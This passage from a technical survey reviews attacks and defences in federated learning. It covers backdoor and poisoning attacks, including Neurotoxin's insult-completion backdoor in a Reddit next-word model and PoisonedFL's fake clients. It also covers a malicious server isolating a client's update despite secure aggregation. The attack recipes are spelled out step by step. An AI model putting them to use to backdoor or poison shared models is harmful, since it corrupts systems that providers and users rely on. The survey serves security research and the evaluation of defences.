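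The experiments used digits written by 3,383 people, and the attacker wanted the model to read sevens written by 30 of them as ones. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, honest clients also held these sevens, correctly labelled. About 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the parameters reduced the backdoor further. The noise was much weaker than differential privacy requires, so the combination is called "weak differential privacy".

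The attack also became much less effective when fewer than 1% of the clients were malicious. Sun and colleagues claimed only that clipping limits known attacks, and they said that an attacker with many rounds might do better. Clipping is harder to combine with secure aggregation because the server can't measure a masked update, so each client would have to prove that its update is short enough.

Clipping worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested three backdoors on Reddit comments. With a clipping limit of 10, they still worked 60% to 70% of the time, and adding weak noise lowered the success rate of the first two by only about five percentage points. A much stricter limit would presumably have helped more but made the model somewhat worse.

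### Split triggers and rare inputs

Two papers in 2020 looked for backdoors that don't depend on one conspicuous update. In *DBA* (short for "distributed backdoor attack"), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) split the trigger among several clients. If the trigger is a pattern of four small bars, each of four malicious clients trains on pictures with one of the bars, and the attacker later triggers the backdoor in the finished model with a picture containing all four. They reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker using the whole pattern. However, the split attack also had four times as many attackers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the trigger.

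*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes edge-case backdoors, in which the attacker mislabels rare inputs from the tail of the data distribution. Honest clients hardly ever have such examples, so they can't correct the model's behaviour on them. For CIFAR-10, the attacker collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them "truck". In the other tasks, the attacker labelled handwritten sevens from Swedish church records as ones, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

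The attacker can check that an example is rare enough by fitting a probability distribution to the model's second-to-last-layer outputs on ordinary examples, then measuring how unlikely the candidate's output is under that distribution. The attacker then mixes rare examples with ordinary ones, because rare examples alone can push the attacker's update too far from those of honest participants.

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker only poisons data. With one attacker every ten rounds, this planted the backdoor despite clipping or a rule based on the geometric median. Each update was small, but the effects added up. This version failed against Krum on both pictures and tweets. In a stronger version, the attacker also controls the training and regularly pulls the local model back to within a fixed distance of the global model. With a well-chosen distance, this version got past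 every defence tested, including Krum and weak noise.

The attack became weaker but still worked fairly well when honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels. A backdoor for one airline's planes does limited harm because it affects few pictures. Wang and colleagues were more concerned that an attacker could target the handwriting or clothes of groups of people who appear rarely in the data.

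Defences can hurt the same groups. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest pictures to ten honest clients, and Krum never selected any of these clients during training. In another test, an honest client had 588 extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes. Krum kept the attacker out, but it also rejected this client, and the model did badly on those planes.

The paper also proves that backdoors exist whenever small changes to the input can fool the model. If a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ is enough to fool it on each rare example, an attacker can get the same wrong answers on the unchanged examples by altering one layer's weights by at most

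$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of rare examples and $\rho$ measures how distinct the layer's input vectors are for different examples. The layer's output on ordinary examples stays the same. The theorem requires the input vectors for all the examples, ordinary and rare, to be linearly independent, so each vector must have at least as many components as there are examples. The theorem therefore makes backdoors seem plausible in very wide networks but doesn't cover a narrow network trained on millions of pictures.

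### Parameters that honest clients leave alone

The attacker can also target rarely used parameters instead of rare inputs. A word model stores a list of numbers for each word, and a client changes only the lists for words that appear in its text. In the 2018 Reddit model, these lists made up 94% of all parameters, which helps explain why some word backdoors lasted. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) poisoned only the lists of rare words. Clipping slowed the attack, but the backdoor ended up nearly as strong as it did without clipping. Even when the added noise visibly hurt the main task, the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time.

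Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, extended the idea to all parameters. Most of the length of an honest gradient comes from a small number of parameters, so the attacker avoids those:

1. It compares the latest global model with the previous one to see how much each parameter changed.
2. It marks the few percent that changed most.
3. It trains on its backdoor data but sets the gradient of the marked parameters to zero at every step.

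Honest clients' later updates then mostly change other parameters and leave the backdoor in place. Zhang and colleagues measured the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds from the attacker's departure until the backdoor works less than half the time. Their main test used a next-word model for Reddit with 8,000 clients. Ten clients took part in each round, at most one of them malicious, and the server clipped all updates. The backdoors made the model complete phrases such as "people in Athens are" and "roads in Portugal are" with insults.

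| Rounds with an attacker | "People in…", ordinary attack | "People in…", Neurotoxin | "Roads in…", ordinary attack | "Roads in…", Neurotoxin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 11 | 67 | 18 | 54 |
| 60 | 18 | 110 | 63 | 147 |
| 80 | 44 | 197 | 124 | 235 |
| 100 | 55 | 235 | 159 | 173 |

The gain in lifespan ranges from almost nothing to a factor of six. It is largest for common phrases, where honest clients would otherwise soon overwrite the hidden behaviour. The attacker also has to mark the right share of parameters. For another group of phrases, marking 3% raised the lifespan from 78 rounds to 187, but marking 15% lowered it to 22 because it left the attacker too few of the parameters it needed.

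Noise added by the server shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, a larger drop than the ordinary attack's, from 17 to 13. Honest updates already disturb the parameters an ordinary backdoor uses, whereas the parameters Neurotoxin uses changed little until the server added noise. With noise, Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted about three times as long as the ordinary one.

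### FoolsGold, FLAME and CRFL

FoolsGold, the 2018 rule that gives less weight to clients with similar updates, measures similarity by the angle between updates. It fails against a lone attacker because there is no second malicious update to compare. Multiplying the attacker's update by 100 doesn't make it easier to detect, because its direction stays the same. Several attackers can avoid detection by splitting their update into parts at right angles. To add (6, 8), for example, one sends (6, 0) and the other sends (0, 8), which FoolsGold treats as unrelated. The rule can also reduce the weight of honest clients with similar data.

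FLAME (2022) measures how close the updates are to each other, keeps the main cluster and discards the rest. It then clips the remaining updates to a limit that adapts to the updates, and adds noise. *DOPA* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack by a single client, tested FLAME with an allowance for up to two attackers and a search for a cluster of all the other clients. The clustering fails when a malicious update lies inside the main cluster, which the penalty term in the 2018 attack is designed to achieve. It also fails when honest clients differ so much that FLAME discards them rather than the attacker.

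CRFL, from 2021, limits the effect of a backdoor without identifying the attacker. The server clips the global model's parameters and adds noise to them, then takes a vote among many noisy copies of the model to get the final answer. If the vote is clear, a slightly different model would have given the same answer, so CRFL can certify that no backdoor below a certain strength changed it. The certificate holds only if the attack stays within assumed limits, such as how many clients are malicious and how far they scale their updates. A server that allows for stronger attacks can certify fewer answers.

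### The same attacks under common conditions

These papers are hard to compare because they differ in number of attackers, attack timing and data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, reran many of the attacks and defences in one system. In the main tests, 10% of the clients were malicious and the server picked clients at random. The attack started after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, and training then continued for another 300 rounds without the attackers.

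They also found mistakes in published code. The A3FL attack used pixel values that no real picture can have, and fixing this made it much weaker. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent. All rows except the last give the average over the final 30 rounds of a long attack. In the last row, the attackers took part in one round and scaled their updates. A3FL and IBA optimise the trigger against the current model instead of using a fixed one.

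| Attack | Averaging | Clipping | FoolsGold | Krum | FLAME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 48.9 | 86.5 | 5.1 | 84.2 |
| Split patch (DBA) | 37.8 | 9.5 | 22.6 | 1.8 | 49.6 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 14.5 | 32.5 | 58.0 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 31.9 | 99.6 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fixed patch, one round | 99.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 75.8 | not given |

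Model replacement works against plain averaging, and clipping stops it. On handwritten characters, clipping reduced the success of the one-round attack from 87.6% to 0.5%. But clipping made little difference to a slow attack with a fixed patch, as Wang and colleagues had warned. The 10% share of malicious clients in these tests matters, because Sun and colleagues had found that backdoors became much less effective when the share was below 1%.

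FoolsGold and FLAME did worse than no defence against the fixed patch. On CIFAR-10, only 4.1% of the updates FLAME discarded were malicious, compared with about 15% if it had discarded updates at random. Dao and colleagues counted only rounds with at least one attacker. FLAME was therefore mostly removing honest clients, which gave the attackers a larger share of the remaining updates. FoolsGold's accuracy was 10.2% when nobody attacked, compared with 74.8% for averaging. Dao and colleagues describe CRFL but report no results for it.

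The best detector tested on CIFAR-10 was a version of MultiKrum, which caught about 83% of malicious updates. However, it was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would have. On the handwritten characters, it caught 26% of the fixed-patch updates and 2% of those with rare inputs.

Backdoors triggered by rare inputs outlasted those triggered by a fixed patch on only one of the two datasets. On the handwritten characters, the rare-input backdoor survived for 198 rounds after the attack, compared with 48 for the fixed patch. On CIFAR-10, its success rate barely reached 50% during the attack and fell below that as soon as the attackers left, while the fixed patch lasted 263 rounds. Neurotoxin's advantage depended on the malicious clients training on the same data. When their data differed, they avoided different parameters, so together they changed many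 that honest clients also use.

The claims for split triggers held up least well. With the same total number of trigger pixels, the split patch was less effective than the whole one on CIFAR-10 and had almost no effect on the handwritten characters. The split attack became stronger and lasted longer when Dao and colleagues put all the attackers into every round, as in the original experiments.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, separated the effects of adding attackers and splitting the trigger, which the 2020 comparison had combined. In 875 training runs, they compared one attacker using the whole trigger, several attackers each using the whole trigger, and the same number of attackers each using one piece. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every case, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among them changed it by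 between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. Most of DBA's reported advantage therefore came from having more attackers.

Splitting the trigger can still help if the pieces are far apart. DBA's compact layout brought no gain, but placing the pieces in the four corners of the picture beat the whole trigger on three image datasets. After repair with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, the corner version's success rate was 23 points higher than the whole trigger's.

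In models trained on pieces of the trigger, a single piece can set off the backdoor. The best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger, so a test that uses only the full trigger misses several other patterns that activate the backdoor.

All these experiments used patches. The optimised triggers in BackFed are stronger, but part of their success isn't due to a backdoor. IBA's trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test pictures before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates, because it imitates features of the target class. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) instead uses triggers that fit the meaning of the picture, like the green cars of 2018. Such triggers are a harder test for repair methods. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out, Neural Cleanse works only against pixel patterns, so it couldn't reconstruct a trigger such as a car's colour.

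## A test under the conditions of deployed systems

Most of the untargeted attacks described so far need at least 10% of the clients, and some need almost half. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) asked whether anyone could control that many clients in a deployed system. State-of-the-art attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones.

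At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent phones that are already infected or hide malicious code in a popular app. Either way, the attacker would have to evade malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the attacker could use the same access to steal logins, commit advertising fraud or spread ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a double-digit percentage of phones, but could probably also take over the server, which these attacks assume is honest.

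They therefore set much lower limits, at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only poison data and 0.01% for those who can write updates directly. The limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measurements of real attacks.

A limit on the percentage of clients an attacker controls may make sense for Gboard but be too low for a smaller app. For Gboard, 0.01% of clients is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. For an app with a million users, 0.01% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500, and the attacker could buy 1% of the clients for $250,000. Yet Shejwalkar and colleagues apply the same limits to every system with thousands of clients or more.

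### Two realistic attackers

They classify untargeted attackers by whether they change data or updates, whether they can see the model during training, and whether they act once or continuously. They consider only two of the eight combinations practical.

One attacker poisons the data once, before training starts, and never sees the model during training. The other breaks into phones, reads the global model whenever the server selects one of them, and writes a new false update each time. The second attacker is stronger but can control fewer phones.

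They also designed new data poisoning and model poisoning attacks. The data poisoner mislabels examples and chooses how many to use based on the server's aggregation rule. If the server averages updates, more mislabeled examples produce a larger and more harmful update. MultiKrum discards such large updates, so against it the attacker uses only about as many examples as an honest client has. The model poisoner trains the model to increase its loss on ordinary examples, then scales the update to do the most damage under the server's rule.

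With so few malicious phones, most rounds include no attacker at all, whereas a dishonest institution takes part in every round.

### Results with plain averaging

The tests with many clients used FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits, 34,000 clients), CIFAR-10 (1,000 clients) and Purchase (shopping records, 5,000 clients). The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. These are the accuracies with plain averaging:

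| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is reasonable for data poisoning, but a loss of nine or ten points to model poisoning is large. They call even a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a deployed system. The paper's FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent. The introduction gives a loss of ten points for model poisoning and two for data poisoning, while the results section gives about two and five, respectively.

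The way they measure accuracy makes the model-poisoning figures look even better. They report the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its update by as much as 10²⁰, and they note that one such update prevents any further learning. A model that reached 73.4% in round 200 and was useless from round 201 would therefore count as 73.4% accurate.

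This probably happened often. The FEMNIST test had 500 rounds with 50 clients each, or 25,000 selections. At 0.01%, an average of 2.5 selections would be malicious, with a 92% chance of at least one. The figures in the table are best read as what a provider would keep if it saved old copies of the model and went back to the best one.

In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) raised the related objection that security is about the worst case, and that a single malicious client can do great damage if the server happens to select it near the end of training. A provider would surely notice an update multiplied by 10²⁰, but plain averaging would not stop it.

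Two of the datasets also have too few clients to make exactly 0.01% of them malicious, since that would be a tenth of a client out of 1,000 or half a client out of 5,000. Presumably, each selected client in the experiments was malicious with the right probability, which gives the right average but doesn't represent a fixed group of infected phones.

### Simple rules and size limits

The case for robustness is much stronger when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested clipping, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean. Within their limits for the number of attackers, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any dataset. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

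Clipping did about as well as the more elaborate rules and takes far less computation. It only has to measure the length of each update, while MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons of very long vectors in a round with 5,000 clients. Unlike clipping, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean also require the number of malicious clients in the round as an input. On FEMNIST with 10% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping.

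Some rules lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attacker, averaging and clipping both reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for Bulyan, 64.1% for CRFL and 46.9% for Krum. A provider who expects one malicious phone in 10,000 would lose far more accuracy by using Krum than from the attack.

Clipping showed a weakness over longer periods, losing up to five points in a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost nothing in the same run. Clipping's loss is still modest, given that 0.1% is ten times the paper's realistic limit for this attacker.

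An even simpler measure, limiting how many examples each client may use, may be enough against data poisoning. In the main tests, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. On these two datasets, attacks by up to 1% of clients had a negligible effect even when each malicious client used 1,000 times the honest average and the server used plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend the limit. The server can't see the data, so the software on the phone has to enforce it. This works against a data poisoner, who doesn't control that software, but a model poisoner can ignore the limit.

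The study covers only untargeted attacks. Its limits are less reassuring for backdoors, since eight clients, about 0.01% of the total, were enough to plant a word backdoor in the 2018 Reddit experiment.

### Groups of institutions

For institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that each collect data from many people, some of whom supply poisoned data. With plain averaging, the attack had almost no effect when the dishonest people were spread evenly, because honest people outnumbered them within each organisation. It also had almost no effect when they were concentrated in a few organisations, because the unaffected organisations outnumbered those few.

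The paper doesn't test institutions that send false updates, on the grounds that such attacks are impractical. An outsider would have to break into a bank and stay there unnoticed throughout training. A dishonest member would risk a breach of contract and perhaps criminal charges. These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they come from law and ordinary computer security, not from the training method. The paper's introduction gives competing banks as an example of clients that don't trust each other. A bank that cheated would take part in every round, and with plain averaging it could set the result to anything it liked.

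### Fake clients

The estimates of what an attacker can afford assume that every malicious client is a real phone. Cao and Gong argue that fake clients are much cheaper. Free programs can emulate several Android phones on one ordinary computer. The attacker has full control over an emulated phone and doesn't need to get past malware protection.

A fake client has no real data, so it can't estimate what honest updates look like. The MPAF attack needs only the global model $w^t$, which the server sends to every selected client. The attacker picks a model $w'$ with random parameters, and all fake clients send

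$$\lambda\,(w' - w^t)$$

with a large $\lambda$, to drag the global model towards the useless one. If a parameter is 2.00 in the global model and −1.00 in the random one, every fake client sends a huge negative number. The trimmed mean discards these numbers but, as in the seven-client example, still comes out a little too low. On Purchase, fake clients equal to 10% of the genuine ones reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%.

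Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, developed this idea into a stronger attack called PoisonedFL. They noticed that in many attacks, the malicious updates partly cancel each other out across rounds. Under MPAF, more than 35% of the parameters in a malicious update changed direction from one round to the next. If an attacker moves a parameter by 0.01 each round for 1,000 rounds, it shifts by 10 in total when the direction stays the same, but typically by only about 0.3 when the direction is random.

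PoisonedFL therefore keeps its directions fixed:

1. Before the attack, the attacker randomly chooses +1 or −1 for each parameter. This list of signs, $s$, stays the same throughout training.
2. In each round, the attacker takes the last change in the global model and subtracts an estimate of its own contribution. The sizes of what remains, scaled to a total length of 1, form a vector $v^t$, which imitates how much honest clients change each parameter.
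3. Every fake client sends the same update, where $\odot$ means multiplying parameter by parameter:

$$g^t = c^t\,\|w^{t-1} - w^{t-2}\|\; v^t \odot s$$

4. The attacker checks whether the global model has moved in the chosen directions over the last 50 rounds. If it hasn't, the server is probably discarding the false updates, so the attacker lowers $c^t$ by 30%. The factor starts at 8 and never falls below 0.5.

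The check in step 4 works like a test for a biased coin. If the attack has no effect on a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 of them will match the chosen signs by chance. Chance alone would produce more than about 501,200 matches less than 1% of the time, so an attacker that sees that many can conclude that the updates are getting through. The attacker can run this check without knowing which defence the server uses.

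In the main experiments, Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. They let the attacker see every honest update in Min-Max, the attack from 2021, but only the global model in MPAF and PoisonedFL. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%.

| Rule | No attack | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 65.8% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
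| Clipping | 65.0% | 37.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Median | 65.5% | 45.5% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3% | 51.0% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| MultiKrum | 65.3% | 55.2% | 65.2% | 10.0% |
| FLTrust | 65.2% | 65.8% | 66.0% | 11.2% |
| FLAME | 62.5% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 19.9% |

Across five datasets and nine training methods, PoisonedFL reduced the model to roughly random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. MultiKrum and FLAME had stopped MPAF almost completely because they discard whole updates that look unusual. According to the supplement to the 2025 conference version, about 32% of PoisonedFL's updates got past MultiKrum on Purchase and 44% got past FLAME. On average, FLTrust gave the false updates slightly higher trust scores than the honest ones.

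Xie and colleagues then tried to stop their own attack. A server can look for clients whose updates never change sign, but the attacker can avoid this by reversing about 8% of the signs at random in each round and making those values tiny. The server can also look for clients that send identical updates, which the attacker can prevent by adding noise. The published tests of these two detectors used only the median, the trimmed mean and clipping. The noise has to be larger than the update, so a rule such as MultiKrum might catch the attack more easily.

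PoisonedFL refutes the idea that clipping is enough however many clients the attacker controls, but it doesn't refute the 2022 results. Xie and colleagues tested no share of fake clients below 1%, and even at 5%, MultiKrum and FLAME still withstood the attack on CIFAR-10. For Gboard, 5% would mean 50 million emulated phones. Their CIFAR-10 training also lasted 10,000 rounds, ten times as long as in the 2022 tests, which gives malicious updates that push steadily in one direction more time to add up.

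The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a provider can keep fake clients out. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that it can, and say that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before deploying federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that every deployed system has such checks. To show how numerous fake accounts can be, they cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year.

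In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept that nobody can add fake clients to Gboard or Siri on a large scale, but think that apps built on third-party code may be exposed. They also describe an attacker who breaks into a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses it to supply many fake clients with realistic data. This removes the main handicap of attacks with fake clients, which is that the attacker doesn't know what honest updates look like.

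### Poisoned data that imitates stronger attacks

The 2022 study allows ten times as many data poisoners as model poisoners because data poisoners don't have to break into the phones. It also treats each data poisoner as less harmful, partly because training data can produce only certain gradients. For example, the function max(x, y) returns the larger of two numbers, and its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1. No training example can produce a gradient of 50 for this function, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update.

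Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi weakened this argument in 2025, when they found that poisoned data can imitate attacks on gradients. An attacker may not need a gradient that no data could produce if poisoned data can do similar harm. However, the gradient an example produces depends on the model's current parameters. Imitating a gradient would be much harder for the data poisoner in the 2022 study, who never sees those parameters and chooses the data only once.

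*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) showed that an attacker can damage the global model without any false data. A malicious client repeatedly trains on examples that are difficult for a separate model, rather than picking examples at random as in ordinary training. The labels are correct and the client's training error stays low, but the global model gets worse at everything else. Limiting the number of examples wouldn't help, because the attack adds none.

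With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, BadSampler reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.1% to 39.8% under plain averaging. Ordinary label flipping reduced it by only 1.9 points in the same test. BadSampler's best version reduced accuracy by 10.1 points under the trimmed mean, 9.1 under Krum and 9.0 under FLTrust. With 5% of clients malicious, accuracy under plain averaging fell by 8.6 points.

Liu and colleagues describe up to 10% malicious clients as practical and cite the 2022 study for their settings, but that study's limit for data poisoning is 0.1%. Even 0.1% may be too high for BadSampler, because the attacker has to replace the part of the training software that selects examples, and the 0.1% limit applies only because a data poisoner doesn't alter the software. If BadSampler requires breaking into the phone, the relevant limit is 0.01%, a thousandth of the share in the main test.

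A common benchmark could help settle how data poisoning compares with model poisoning. *SoK* put 15 attacks and 17 defences into one system, with three training algorithms and several degrees of heterogeneity, because most earlier papers had tested defences against only one of the two types. The benchmark can show whether one defence handles both types, but it can't show which type does more harm to overall accuracy. Its model-poisoning attacks mainly aim to lower overall accuracy, while its data-poisoning attacks, such as targeted label flipping, aim for particular wrong answers.

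### Evidence from real systems

All these results come from simulations on public datasets, since the data behind deployed systems are private. Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues cite a documented attack on a deployed federated system. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rarely worth mounting, because an untargeted attack that lowers accuracy by a few points would be hard to notice. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a provider whose model reaches 80% cannot know that it could have reached 85%.

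## A server that sends its clients different models

Secure aggregation is meant to protect clients from a server they don't trust. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can get around it without breaking any cryptography, just by sending different models to different clients in the same round.

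### How the masks cancel

In the three-client example from the first section, A and B share the random number 20, A and C share 35, and B and C share 50. All sums are modulo 100. The first client in each pair adds the shared number and the second subtracts it, so these masks cancel in the total.

In a real system, each pair of clients agrees on a secret $s_{ij}$ by exchanging keys through the server, which can't work out the secret from the messages it passes on. A pseudorandom generator $G$ stretches the secret into a list of numbers as long as the model. Client $i$, whose update is $v_i$, sends

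$$y_i = v_i + \sum_{j > i} G(s_{ij}) - \sum_{j < i} G(s_{ij})$$

If C's phone goes offline, nobody subtracts the 35 and the 50, so the other clients have to help the server reconstruct C's masks. As Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) explain in *Flamingo*, if C's message then arrives late, the server can remove the reconstructed masks and read C's update. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own. The other clients help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its individual mask, but never both.

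### Isolating one client's update

Suppose the server wants to know client A's update. It sends A the real model and sends clients B and C a model that produces an update of 0 on any data.

| Client | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 + 20 + 35 | 59 |
| B | 0 | 0 − 20 + 50 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0 − 35 − 50 = −85 | 15 |

The total is 104, so the "sum" of the three updates is 4, which is A's update.

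Such a model is easy to build. Many networks use layers that compute $\max(0, \theta x + b)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ and $b$ are parameters. If the server sets $\theta$ to 0 and $b$ to −1, the layer outputs 0 for every input. A small change to either parameter doesn't change this output, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the layer. In a plain network, the server only has to disable the first layer and keep the other $b$ terms at or below zero. The last layer's $b$ terms may still receive a gradient, but the server can ignore them because they are a tiny share of the parameters.

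The attack also works with federated averaging, where clients return whole models. If there are 100 clients, the 99 that aren't the target return the disabled model unchanged. The server sent them that model, so it can subtract 99 copies from the sum and is left with the target's model.

Adding clients normally improves privacy, because each client's update becomes a smaller part of the sum. In this attack, each additional client contributes zero, so the attack works as well with a million clients as with three. But it targets one client per round, so reading everyone's updates takes as many rounds as there are clients.

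The server can then search for training data that would have produced the isolated update. It starts from a guess, computes the gradient for that guess, and adjusts the guess until the gradient matches the update. Pasquini and colleagues show pictures they reconstructed this way. How much a server can recover depends on the search method and the data, but the attack gives it the same update it would have received if the client had never masked it.

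A server that sends its clients different models violates integrity, because all clients in a round should train the same model, but the resulting harm is to privacy. The security proofs for secure aggregation remain correct. They guarantee that the server learns nothing beyond the sum of the inputs, under the assumption that it has no control over honest clients' inputs. In federated learning the server has some control over those inputs, because each client's update depends on the model the server sent.

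The victim, A, sees nothing unusual, but B and C can notice this attack because an update of exactly zero is very unlikely in normal training. If they refuse to take part, the server has too few participants to unmask anything.

A second attack, which is much harder to notice, tests whether the target is currently training on a particular picture. The server prepares the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient only if that picture is present, and disables the same two parameters in everyone else's model. The other parameters train more or less normally. In the network that Pasquini and colleagues used, two parameters were about 0.0007% of the total, and many parameters receive no gradient in honest training anyway. On three collections of small photographs, the test never missed a picture that was present, and its errors were all false alarms, often caused by similar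 pictures. Overall accuracy was about 99% when the target trained on up to 128 pictures at a time, and above 96% in the worst setting.

Random noise is only a partial remedy. If the server is supposed to add it, a malicious server can leave it out. Clients can add noise themselves, but this considerably reduces accuracy, and any information that still leaks can then be traced to one person.

### Tying the masks to the model

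Clients could compare hashes of their models. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the model does. Each client would sign its hash so that the server couldn't alter it on the way to the others. The comparison often takes an extra round of messages, though, and phones may go offline in the meantime.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore also proposed making the masks depend on the model. In Flamingo's version, each pair of clients derives a fresh seed $h_{ij}$ for the round and appends the hash of the model $M$ before generating the mask:

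$$G\big(h_{ij} \,\|\, \mathrm{Hash}(M)\big)$$

If everyone has the same model, the masks cancel as before. If the server tries the attack on A again, A still adds 20 and 35. But B and C have a different model from A, so B subtracts an unrelated number, say 71 instead of 20, and C subtracts 8 instead of 35. B and C have the same model as each other, so the mask they share, say 66, still cancels. A sends 59, B sends 95 (0 − 71 + 66 = −5), and C sends 26 (0 − 8 − 66 = −74). The total is 180, so the server gets 80, a random number from which it learns nothing about A's 4.

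The defence adds little work because the clients already generate masks. Each client only has to hash the model once, which takes far less computation than training it, and nobody sends an extra message. Ma and colleagues say that the defence adds no overhead to Flamingo.

The hash guarantees only that the clients have the same model, so the server can still send all of them the same harmful one. The clients also need a trustworthy list of each other's public keys, or the server could pose as the other clients. The method doesn't suit asynchronous training, where clients legitimately work on different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues left that problem open.

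### Which systems check

Pasquini and colleagues wrote that existing implementations did nothing to prevent the attack. It is unclear whether deployed systems such as Gboard now check for it. The 2025 survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommends verifying that all clients hold the same model, and some recent research designs do so. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), clients receive authentication codes for the model from several intermediate servers and stop if the codes differ. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) divides the clients into committees and checks that all committees received the same parameters.

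*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) can't use Flamingo's method because its protocol has no pairwise masks. It suggests that clients send their hashes to a committee of other clients, which takes a majority vote and excludes anyone whose hash differs. In the attack on A, the majority would hold the disabled model, so the committee would exclude A and the server would be left with a sum of zeros.

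### Proving that a hidden update is small

Because secure aggregation hides malicious updates too, the server can't apply rules such as Krum or the median. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that clients could jointly compute such rules with general-purpose cryptography, but the overhead would be prohibitive. A size limit is much easier to enforce, because it applies to each update separately and each client can prove that its own update complies.

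The client sends a commitment, which fixes the numbers in its update without revealing them. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server check that the committed numbers meet a condition without revealing anything else about them.

Armadillo's proof relies on the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is a sum of four squares. Suppose the limit on an update's length is 5 and the update is (3, −2), with a squared length of 13. The client finds four numbers whose squares make up the difference from 25, and proves that

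$$3^2 + (-2)^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 5^2$$

without revealing any number on the left. An update of (6, 2) has a squared length of 40, and no four squares add up to −15. In arithmetic modulo 100, however, −15 is the same as 85, which is 9² + 2². A dishonest client could use 9, 2, 0 and 0 to reach 125, which counts as 25. The client therefore also has to prove that its numbers are too small for the total to wrap around. RoFL uses range proofs instead, which show that a hidden number lies between two limits.

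A small update can still corrupt the sum if the client masks it wrongly. If C subtracted 30 more than agreed, the sum would be off by 30. RoFL therefore also lets the server verify that the masks in the clients' messages add up to the total the server removes.

### What the proofs cost

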